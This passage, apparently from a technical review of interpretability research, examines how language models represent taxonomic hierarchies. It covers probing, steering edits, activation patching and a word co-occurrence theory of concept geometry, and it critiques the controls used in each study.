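In one control, Sakata and colleagues paired every child concept in the test set with a wrong parent from the same level of the taxonomy. Accuracy fell from 0.74–0.84, depending on the model, to 0.007–0.018. They conclude that LHE captures individual child–parent pairs, not just the difference between narrow and broad concepts.

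The conclusion is right, but the control adds little support for it. All the candidate parents are at the same level, so knowing that a parent is broader than its child would not help to choose one. The shuffled score also has to be low, because every previously correct prediction now counts as an error. With an original accuracy of 0.75, the shuffled score can't exceed 0.25.

A more useful control would leave the parents' hidden states as they are and change the map. If "Tokyo" and "Japan" already have similar hidden states, even a poor map might pair them correctly. Some of the study's other experiments are close to this control. With a single map for all domains and levels, Llama 3.1 8B still had an accuracy of 0.66, and many maps fitted on one domain identified parents fairly well in another. A good part of the accuracy therefore does not depend on a rule specific to the taxonomy.

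The control for steering is more informative because it shows that the direction of the edit matters. Replacing the edit with a random one of the same length reduced the success rate from 0.56 to 0.0014. The edits also had side effects. When the researchers applied a Japan-to-France edit, for example, to a place in a third country, 21% of the model's previously correct answers became wrong. The figure was 19% for the SVM's edits, which were much less effective.

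### Where reading and steering part

Parents that LHE can read accurately are sometimes hard to change. Each table cell gives accuracy, then steering success, on examples shared by all four models.

| | Locations | Research topics | Persons | Organizations | Organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.69 / 0.14 | 0.92 / 0.69 | 0.96 / 0.75 | 0.90 / 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.12 | 0.88 / 0.64 | 0.96 / 0.52 | 0.75 / 0.53 |
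| Qwen3 8B | 0.77 / 0.55 | 0.62 / 0.19 | 0.92 / 0.46 | 0.98 / 0.52 | 0.81 / 0.35 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.76 / 0.55 | 0.58 / 0.12 | 0.85 / 0.25 | 0.90 / 0.46 | 0.80 / 0.12 |

For organisms in Qwen3 14B, LHE reads the parent correctly in 80% of cases but can change it in only 12%. Amnesic probing had found a similar gap between the information that can be decoded from a model and the information the model uses.

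The choice of layer may have contributed to the result for Qwen3 14B, so the result doesn't establish that the model makes no use of its knowledge of the parents. In Llama 3.1 8B, edits succeeded in 40% of cases when restricted to layers 1 to 10, 4% in layers 12 to 21, and 0.2% in layers 21 to 30. By the later layers, the model has probably already copied the relevant information from the name to other tokens. Tuning selected concept vectors from layer 25 of 40 for Qwen3 14B, much later than layer 12 of 32 for Llama 3.1 8B. Vectors from such a late layer may be poorly suited to the early layers, where edits have the most effect.

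A low steering score also partly reflects how the prompt is written. When Sakata and colleagues replaced the multiple-choice question with plain sentences such as "Babe Ruth is a", steering success for persons in Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.64 to 0.92, while accuracy stayed almost the same. In Qwen3 8B, steering success rose from 0.51 to 0.77.

Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, also affected steering more than reading. In two Llama models, it lowered reading accuracy by 0.04 to 0.05 and steering success by 0.07 to 0.10.

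The gap between reading and steering was largest when the researchers used a map from one domain in another. Accuracy often stayed fairly high, but steering success dropped sharply, to nearly zero for some pairs of domains. Sakata and colleagues conclude that the directions a model uses differ between domains. They also compared how each domain's concept vectors are arranged in space using persistent homology, which tracks how points join into groups and loops as the balls drawn around them grow. The average distance between two hierarchical domains was 1.88, compared with 4.87 between a domain and a baseline without a hierarchy.

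They take this as evidence that all five domains share a similar organisation. But the points for the domains were concept vectors, which they had averaged, passed through a low-rank inverse and scaled to length 1, while the text baselines were hidden states of random nouns, taken directly from the model. This processing could make the domains resemble each other regardless of hierarchy. A better baseline would apply the same steps to concepts grouped under false parents.

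### Changing the parent and asking about the grandparent

In the study's most direct test of a hierarchy, Sakata and colleagues changed only the immediate parent and then asked the model about higher ancestors. If an edit moves Tokyo from Japan to China, the model should still place it in Eastern Asia. If the edit moves it to France, the region should change to Western Europe and the continent to Europe. They used a separate prompt for each level, with examples to show which level the answer should name.

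The table shows the success rates for Llama 3.1 8B. An edit is near if the old and new parents share a grandparent, as with baseball player and golfer, and far if they don't, as with baseball player and physicist.

| | Near edit: parent changes | Near edit: grandparent stays | Far edit: parent changes | Far edit: grandparent changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 0.42 | 0.85 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
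| Research topics | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Persons | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.71 |
| Organizations | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.78 |
| Organisms | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The high rates of unchanged grandparents are weak evidence, because an edit that does nothing would also leave the grandparent unchanged. Without any edit, the models chose the correct ancestor in 59 to 100% of cases, depending on the model and domain. For locations, input averaging preserved ancestors slightly better than LHE, but it was the worst method at changing them.

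The changes are more informative because without an edit they occurred in at most 23% of cases, and usually almost never. Averaged over all domains, LHE produced the required changes in 30 to 45% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 16 to 30% for the SVM. In most failures, including 86% of those in Llama 3.1 8B, the top answer stayed the same.

After far edits, the grandparent changed more often than the parent. Among the 28 people, the grandparent changed for about 20 and the parent for only one. If the model worked out the grandparent from the parent, we would expect the opposite, because a change would have to reach the parent first. For edits that should also change the continent, the success rates were 0.30 for the country, 0.56 for the region and 0.63 for the continent. In at least a third of these cases, the model came to prefer the new continent without preferring the new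 country.

The sums from earlier sections suggest an explanation. If "baseball player" is v₁ + v₂ + v₃, with v₁ for person and v₂ for athlete, then "physicist" is v₁ + v₄ + v₅, with v₄ for scientist. The edit from one to the other is

(v₄ − v₂) + (v₅ − v₃)

The first bracket replaces "athlete" with "scientist" directly, so the model does not need to derive one answer from the other. In a near edit, such as from baseball player to golfer, v₂ cancels out and the grandparent stays the same. This is consistent with all athletes sharing a component, but it doesn't show that the model follows a link from child to parent.

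A model that represented "athlete" only as a list of sports could also pass the test, because removing "baseball player" and adding "physicist" would change the output of both lists. But in such a model, the answers about parent and grandparent should usually change together, so the large difference for persons is some evidence that the model encodes "athlete" separately from the individual sports. The evidence is not strong, because there were only 28 persons and the answer about the grandparent may be easier to change, since that question has fewer possible answers.

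Sakata and colleagues make a similarly limited claim. They report success rates as averages for each level, which don't show that an edit rewrites any one item's whole path or that a change passes through each ancestor in turn.

### Distance and depth in a tree

LHE looks for particular parents. Another approach looks for the shape of the whole tree, and began with grammar. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, trained a matrix B so that the hidden states of a sentence's words reproduce its grammatical tree:

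‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ number of steps between words i and j in the tree
‖Bhᵢ‖² ≈ depth of word i

The researchers trained a separate matrix for each formula. Hewitt's blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* gives the example "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". In its parse tree, "was" is one step from "chef" but four from "store", the word right before it. The distances alone don't show which word is at the top of the tree, but the depths give the direction of each link. The method found such trees in ELMo and BERT but not in simpler baselines.

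If each step down a tree adds a new vector of length 1 at right angles to the others, the squared distance between two concepts equals the number of steps between them, by Pythagoras's theorem. "Baseball player" adds v₃ to "athlete" and "golfer" adds v₆, so their difference, v₃ − v₆, has a squared length of 2, and they are two steps apart. "Baseball player" and "physicist" differ by four such vectors and are four steps apart. A structural probe could therefore read a taxonomy perfectly if concepts had the right angles that Park and colleagues proposed.

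Limisiewicz and Mareček trained probes of this kind on WordNet in *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes* (2020), with random trees as a control for memorisation. *Examining Cross-lingual Contextual Embeddings with Orthogonal Structural Probes* (2021) reports that in multilingual BERT the probes worked best at the fifth layer for WordNet and the seventh for grammar.

Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *H-Probes*, looked for trees that a model uses while it reasons. They made small binary trees with three or seven nodes, labelled the nodes with random numbers, and asked the model for the shortest path from one node to another, sometimes through a third. They then took the hidden states at the nodes in the model's final answer and kept only the ten directions in which those states varied most. They used one probe to read the distance between nodes with a matrix like B,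 but without squaring, and another to read depth with a linear formula.

The largest model, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen trained to reason step by step, gave the exact path in 88.5% of cases. The distance probe did much better than a baseline with shuffled nodes and still worked on trees deeper than those in its training data. The depth probe was weaker, and its readings correlated with the true depths at only 0.37 in the best layer and about 0.2 to 0.3 on correctly solved deeper trees.

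The distance probe may have succeeded for a simpler reason, by reading only the nodes' positions in the answer. Along a shortest path, two nodes three places apart in the answer are also three steps apart in the tree. Half of the 1,000 examples asked for a single shortest path, and on correct answers to those, position alone would give every distance. Shuffling the nodes doesn't control for this, because it also breaks the link between position and distance. Position would also help explain why the distance probe did better on correct answers, and why distance carried over to deeper trees better than depth did. Comparing nodes at equal positions in the answer but different distances in the tree would separate the two explanations.

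To test whether the model uses this information, Dawes and colleagues removed the six directions found by the two probes. Accuracy fell by about as much as when they removed the six directions in which hidden states varied most during the model's reasoning. On school mathematics problems, where a language model had inferred which steps depended on which, removing the distance directions lowered the 14-billion-parameter reasoning model's accuracy by 5.5 percentage points, compared with 2.7 for random directions. An older chat model's accuracy fell by 33.8 points, compared with 6.2 for random directions. In a benchmark task about common ancestors, only 52% of the correct answers stayed correct after the removal, compared with 73% for random directions. But more wrong answers became right, so overall accuracy did not change.

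These trees exist only in the prompt, so the model has to work out from the prompt that node 4 is the parent of node 6, whereas it learned in training that baseball players are athletes. The experiments therefore test how a model handles a tree, not whether it has stored a taxonomy. The same is true of *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues, 2026), which used family trees and other small structures described in the prompt. Its probe uses the distance between two hidden states to detect whether a relation exists, and the direction between them to identify which relation it is. Edits based on the probe changed the models' predictions, but the probe became less accurate as the structures grew.

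### Patching nouns into other sentences

In *Conceptual Hierarchies within LLMs*, Almeida, Zhu and Ning (2026) tested whether narrow and broad concepts occupy different layers. They used activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one run of a model into another. For example, the model reads "A yellow spice from a root is called turmeric", and the researchers save the hidden state at "turmeric" in one layer. The model then reads "The color of a cherry is", and they replace the hidden state at "cherry" in the same layer with the saved one. They take a rise in the score for "yellow" as evidence that the layer stores the concept.

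They repeated this for every layer and summarised the results as a centre of gravity, the average layer number weighted by the size of each layer's effect. If layers 4 and 6 had equally large effects and the other layers had almost none, the centre of gravity would be about 5. The dataset had 892 such prompts about animals, food and trees. The language model Grok-3 had arranged the nouns into 241 concepts, using WordNet as a source.

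Almeida and colleagues checked whether each child had a lower centre of gravity than its parent. In 12 of the 18 combinations of model and category, 61 to 78% of pairs fit this pattern, where chance would give about half. The full range was much wider: for trees, the share was 22% in Llama-2 7B and 89% in Gemma 2 9B. They conclude that narrower concepts tend to come before broader ones, though the order depends on the model and category.

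The statistical support is weaker than it appears. The 45 pairs in the tree category have only six parents between them, so an unusual value for one parent affects seven or eight pairs. The study's binomial test treats the pairs as independent, which makes it too likely to give a significant result.

The prompts also test properties such as colour, not parent relations. Patching in the first layers amounts to swapping the noun, so it should work for almost any word. Patching stops working once the model has passed the colour on to the end of the prompt. The centre of gravity may therefore reflect the layers where the model retrieves a noun's colour, which are not necessarily the layers where it stores the noun's place in a taxonomy.

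The researchers repeated the experiment on attention heads, the parallel units that make up a layer's attention part, patching one head's value vectors at a time. In the two Llama models, children again came first for animals and food. Results were mixed in the other models, and the share for trees in Mistral 7B was 0%. Almeida and colleagues suggest that models spread a concept over several heads, so changing one has little effect. Patching several heads together would test this.

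### What the three methods measure

| | Linear hierarchical encoding | H-Probes | Activation patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy | taxonomies the model learned in training | small trees in the prompt | taxonomies of animals, food and trees |
| Question to the model | what is the parent? | what is the path between nodes? | what is the colour, or another property? |
| Measurement | which parent a child has | distance and depth | layers where a new noun changes the answer |
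| Intervention | add one concept vector and subtract another | remove six directions | replace the whole hidden state |

All three studies changed a model's output by intervening on hidden states, so their evidence goes beyond a correlation between hidden states and labels. In all three, the results varied considerably with the model and the kind of data. In both LHE and H-Probes, a small part of the hidden state was enough for much of the effect. LHE used 160 of 4,096 directions in Llama 3.1 8B, and H-Probes removed six. However, Dawes and colleagues found in H-Probes that their probes read distance and depth more accurately with more than ten directions, so the information is not confined to a few.

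H-Probes and LHE differ most in the layers where they work. H-Probes work best in the middle and later layers, where LHE edits have almost no effect. The two results are compatible, because H-Probes read nodes that the model has just written, while LHE edits a name near the start of the model's computation. The order that Almeida and colleagues found doesn't show when a model connects Ruth with "athlete", because none of their questions concern a parent class. An experiment could patch a physicist's hidden state into Ruth's name, one layer at a time, and ask the model for both Ruth's profession and its parent class. This would show whether the two answers stop changing at the same layer.

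## Word co-occurrence as the source of the geometry, 2026

Any hierarchy in a language model's vectors has to come from patterns in its training text. One of the simplest is how often two words appear near each other. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Andres Nava and Matthieu Wyart prove that, under two simple assumptions, this pattern alone arranges the vectors of word2vec by hierarchy. Word2vec, a method from 2013, learns one vector for each word from the words around it, and that vector is the same in every context. It has no layers and contains nothing designed for hierarchies. Nava and Wyart then looked for the same arrangement in the unembedding vectors of Gemma 2B, the model Park and colleagues used.

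### From word counts to vectors

The theory starts from a table with one row and one column for every word. The entry for words i and j is their association:

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

Pᵢⱼ is the share of pairs of nearby words that consist of i and j, and PᵢPⱼ is the share we would expect if the words were unrelated. The association is 0 if i and j occur together as often as expected, 1 if they do so three times as often, and at most 2.

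Earlier work had shown that word2vec approximately computes the leading eigenvectors of this table. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one per word, and multiplying it by the table scales every number by the same factor, called its eigenvalue. Each eigenvector, multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue, gives one coordinate of every word's vector. An embedding with 100 coordinates uses the 100 eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.

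Nava and Wyart make two assumptions:

1. Apart from noise, the association between two words depends only on the number of steps between them in WordNet.
2. The association is always positive and gets weaker with every step.

### Four words

In a small example hierarchy, flower and tree are plants, bird and fish are animals, and the association between two words halves with each step between them, starting from 1 for a word with itself. Siblings such as flower and tree are two steps apart, one up to their parent and one down, so their association is 1/4. Cousins such as flower and bird are four steps apart, so theirs is 1/16. These values mean that siblings occur together about 29% more often than chance predicts, and cousins about 6% more often.

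| Eigenvector | Flower | Tree | Bird | Fish | Calculation | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common part | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/16 | 1.375 |
| Plants against animals | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 + 1/4 − 1/16 − 1/16 | 1.125 |
| Flower against tree | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 − 1/4 | 0.75 |
| Bird against fish | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 − 1/4 | 0.75 |

The broad split between plants and animals has a larger eigenvalue than the splits within each pair, so it comes first. An embedding with only two coordinates would give flower and tree the same vector but still separate them from bird and fish. This order depends on the second assumption. If cousins had the same association as siblings, all three splits would have an eigenvalue of 0.75.

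The four eigenvectors are perpendicular to each other. The average of flower and tree contains the common part and the plant part, and flower adds a third component perpendicular to both. Word counts can therefore produce the sum v₁ + v₂ + v₃ that Park and colleagues proposed.

### The two theorems

Words such as "plant" and "organism" also occur in text, so the full theory places a word at every node of the tree. Nava and Wyart prove their theorems for trees in which every node above the lowest level has two children, and extend the main results to any fixed number of children. WordNet branches irregularly, so the results hold only approximately for it.

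According to the first theorem, every eigenvector can take one of two forms. A depth pattern gives the same number to all words on the same level. A split pattern belongs to one node, with equal and opposite numbers on that node's two branches and zeros everywhere else. These forms arise because swapping a node's two branches changes no distances in the tree. For a word outside the two branches, their contributions cancel, just as the association of "bird" with "flower" (1/16) cancels its association with "tree" (1/16) in the third row of the table.

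By the second theorem, the largest eigenvalue belongs to a depth pattern in which all the numbers have the same sign. Each node also has a leading split pattern, whose eigenvalue is at least as large for a node with more levels below it as for a node with fewer. The proof works because the calculation for a shorter branch is contained in the calculation for a taller one, and adding rows and columns to a symmetric table can't lower its largest eigenvalue.

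The second assumption ensures that all words on one side of a leading split have the same sign, so "plant", "flower" and "tree" end up together. This part of the proof does not need associations to weaken with distance. The theorem also allows exceptions further down the list, because the top node has several split patterns and its weaker ones can come after the leading splits of nodes below it.

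### Counts from Wikipedia

Nava and Wyart counted word co-occurrences in the English Wikipedia of November 2023. They first removed all words that WordNet does not list as nouns, then counted pairs up to 16 remaining words apart, giving closer pairs more weight. Two paired words could therefore be much more than 16 words apart in the original article, so the counts partly measure whether words belong to the same topic.

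For the tests, they kept 11,735 concepts whose names are single tokens in Gemma and that they could assign to one meaning. They gave each concept a single parent and skipped over any parent without a usable name.

The average association fell roughly exponentially with distance d:

f(d) = 1.967 e^(−1.235d)

Each step leaves about 29% of the association, compared with half in the example. On this curve, a parent and its child occur together about 1.8 times as often as they would by chance, siblings 1.2 times, and words four steps apart only 1.01 times. The eigenvalue of the broad split between our four words then exceeds that of the narrow splits by much less than in the example. In units of a word's association with itself, the values are 1.07 and 0.92. Adding the words "organism", "plant" and "animal" raises the broad split's eigenvalue to 1.38 and leaves the narrow ones at 0.92. The names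 of the parent concepts contribute much of the broad split because "plant", for example, often occurs near both "flower" and "tree".

The decline with distance also appeared among pairs whose closest common ancestor was at the same depth, so it does not merely reflect how specific that ancestor is. But the curve shows averages over many pairs, and the published error bars show the uncertainty in each average, not the spread of individual pairs around it. The theory treats that spread as noise.

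### Tests on word2vec and Gemma

Nava and Wyart calculated word2vec's vectors directly from the 2,048 leading eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues, instead of training it in the usual way. They dropped the real co-occurrence table's negative eigenvalues because ordinary vectors can't reproduce them.

In a small taxonomy of organisms, word2vec and Gemma both matched the theory. The first eigenvector was roughly constant, the second separated plants from animals, and the next two made finer distinctions. The researchers had selected this taxonomy as an illustration, so for a systematic test they drew random trees from WordNet, each with 15 words on four levels. Only 21 top concepts had enough words below them for such trees, and the researchers sampled up to 5,000 trees for each.

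For every tree, they compared the k leading eigenvectors predicted by the theory with the k leading ones of the actual vectors:

g(k) = ‖UₖᵀVₖ‖² / k

The columns of Uₖ and Vₖ are the two sets of eigenvectors. The score g(k) is 1 if both sets span the same space, and k/15 on average if one of the spaces is random. The score compares spaces rather than individual eigenvectors because splits at the same level, such as flower against tree and bird against fish, have equal eigenvalues in theory, so any mixture of their eigenvectors is also an eigenvector. The researchers summarized the results by adding up g(k) − k/15 over all values of k, which gives 0 on average for random spaces and at most 7.

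Word2vec and Gemma both scored well above a baseline in which each concept received the vector of another concept chosen at random. They also beat a stricter baseline that kept each tree's 15 vectors but shuffled them among its positions. The result held with a different formula for the decline and without whitening Gemma's vectors. With smaller trees of seven words, 144 top concepts qualified, and most of them beat the stricter baseline.

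This is good evidence that the vectors reflect the tree, but it is less clear how much of the score comes from the broad splits. Shuffling a tree's words breaks up sibling pairs as well as larger branches, and the summary combines all levels, so similar vectors for siblings could account for part of the advantage. A control that kept sibling pairs together but placed them under false grandparents would test the broad splits separately. Trees with the same top concept also share many words, so the 5,000 trees provide far fewer than 5,000 independent tests.

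The agreement was much weaker inside the models, though the scores were still above both baselines. Nava and Wyart gave Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 1B single words, such as "Animal", and took the hidden states from the middle layer. A single word without a sentence is an unusual input, so this does not show how the middle layers arrange concepts in normal text.

The right angles that Park and colleagues described were only approximate in vectors calculated from the fitted curve, even without noise, and the angles varied more than in Gemma.

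### From word2vec to language models

Next-token prediction is a different task from word2vec's. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, applied singular value decomposition to a table of which words can follow which contexts. This technique is a relative of the eigenvector method for tables whose rows and columns stand for different things. For sentences such as "The organism that grows roots is", the leading pattern separated plants from animals, and the next separated mammals from other animals. A small transformer also learned the broad classes first, distinguishing animals from plants by the 20th pass through its training data and finer groups, such as things that live in water, between the 40th and the 200th.

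This supports the idea that next-token prediction can produce a hierarchy from broad to narrow. But the proof about the order of learning uses a simpler training loss than real models do, and the theory assumes that vectors have at least as many coordinates as there are words in the vocabulary. In simplified samples of real text, single patterns usually had no clear meaning, and combinations of them mostly picked out grammatical groups such as past-tense verbs. Nava and Wyart analysed only the nouns of one tree at a time, so they would not have met this problem. Their results don't imply that taxonomy is the most prominent structure in a model's whole vocabulary.

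Shared next words may not be the only source of such structure. *Beyond Co-occurence* describes an artificial task in which every input has its own label, so no two inputs share a next token. The vectors of inputs with common attributes still formed clusters early in training. With enough model capacity and training time, the clusters disappeared and all the vectors became equally distant from one another.

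Hidden states in context also have structure that simple word vectors lack. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) compares how language models arrange about 300 words relative to each other when each word appears in a short phrase, such as "Thinking of the conceptual category of". The models' arrangements were far more similar to one another than to those of the word vectors word2vec and GloVe. Randomly reassigning the words to different phrases reduced the similarity between models, especially in the deeper layers.

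Hu and colleagues conclude that co-occurrence can't fully explain what the models share. Their conclusion is convincing for the pair counts behind word2vec, but language models also learn from longer patterns in text, which may explain the rest. They did not test for hierarchy, so the additional structure may be unrelated to parent and child concepts. Still, the result is a good reason not to extend a theory of word2vec to hidden layers without further tests.

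### Origin and use

If word2vec has the same geometry as Gemma, the geometry alone can't show that Gemma has a mechanism for handling hierarchies. This comparison is more informative than the earlier result of Golechha and colleagues, who obtained right angles from random vectors. Word2vec has no mechanism that could reason about plants and animals, yet it reproduces the order of splits from broad to narrow, which random vectors don't.

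Nava and Wyart go further and write that the organisation "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it". Their evidence doesn't establish the second part. It shows that co-occurrence is enough to produce the geometry in word2vec, but the same geometry in Gemma could have more than one cause. Training could strengthen a structure that first arose from co-occurrence if that structure helped the model predict text.

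The model may still use the geometry even if it comes from word counts. If all plant words share a component, the model can use that component to raise all their scores at once. Whether it does this when processing text about plants is a separate question.

Language models arrange the months in a circle. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives this circle from how often words occur near each other. January occurs more often near February than near July, and how often two months occur together depends only on the interval between them. This work is a direct forerunner of the theory for hierarchies. The earlier *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) explained analogies such as king and queen in a similar way.

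In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B works out which month is six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, as it would for ordinary numbers, and then converting 14 to February. When they copied the relevant part of the hidden state from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". The model combined the inputs at layer 18, but a circle for the answer could be read reliably at that position only from about layer 22. The model did not use the circle for the addition, although the circle would have been well suited to the task. The circle may still have a role in reading the month or producing the answer, since they did not analyse the conversion.

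A model might likewise have vectors that form a taxonomic tree but use a different mechanism to decide whether a tulip is a plant. Sakata and colleagues made edits that changed answers about parents and grandparents, which suggests that some hierarchical directions affect the output. They obtained those directions from maps fitted to hidden layers and did not compare them with the splits that word counts predict.

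Models can also build a hierarchy that they could not have learned from the training text. David and Fomin (2026), in *Context Is King*, assigned everyday nouns such as "apple", "river" and "chair" to random places in a tree and described the tree in the prompt. In a Gemma model with 31 billion parameters, the distances between hidden states correlated with the words' depths in the tree, at about 0.9 for small trees and 0.73 for larger ones. Reordering the relations in the prompt so that siblings were no longer next to each other hardly changed the correlation with depth, but it reduced the similarity between siblings.

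This geometry differs from the one Nava and Wyart predict. Words at the same depth were close together and parents were furthest from their children, whereas in the co-occurrence theory parents and children have the strongest association. So the model does not seem to reuse its usual arrangement of a taxonomy. David and Fomin tested whether the model uses the structure for invented orders of weekdays, but they did not test this for trees.

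### What would separate the explanations

Words whose co-occurrence patterns don't match their place in WordNet would make a good test of whether co-occurrence explains the geometry. "Whale", for example, may occur more often near words for fish than near words for land mammals. Nava and Wyart compared Gemma with the average curve, so their results don't show whether Gemma's vectors follow WordNet or the actual co-occurrence counts for such words. If Gemma placed "whale" with mammals and word2vec placed it with fish, co-occurrence counts could not be the whole explanation.

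Changing the training text would be a stronger test, but deleting every sentence that mentions both a parent and its child would probably not be enough. When Karkada and colleagues removed all co-occurrences between months from their table, the circle remained, because words such as "ski" and "beach" still connected the months to seasons. "Flower" and "plant" likewise share neighbours such as "garden". Another option would be to train small models on text that states that a "dax", an invented word, is a plant but otherwise uses the word in sentences typical of animals. If a model answered questions about daxes as it does for plants while the vector for "dax" stayed among those for animals, its answers would not depend on this part of the geometry.

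Researchers could test directly whether the model uses the split between plants and animals by removing the direction that separates them and asking questions that require inheritance. For example, they might tell the model that every plant in a valley is poisonous and ask whether a tulip found there is poisonous. If the model could no longer answer, but still could after they instead removed a random direction of similar importance, it would have been using the split. If nothing changed, the split might be like the circle of months in the addition task.

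The same prompt could test the direction of the relation. Facts about all plants apply to tulips, but facts about tulips may not apply to all plants. Association is symmetric, so a model that relied on it alone should extend facts from tulips to plants as readily as from plants to tulips. A model that extended them only from plants to tulips would be using more than similarity. This result would still not establish where the geometry comes from, because the depth patterns in the co-occurrence table also contain information about which of two words is broader.
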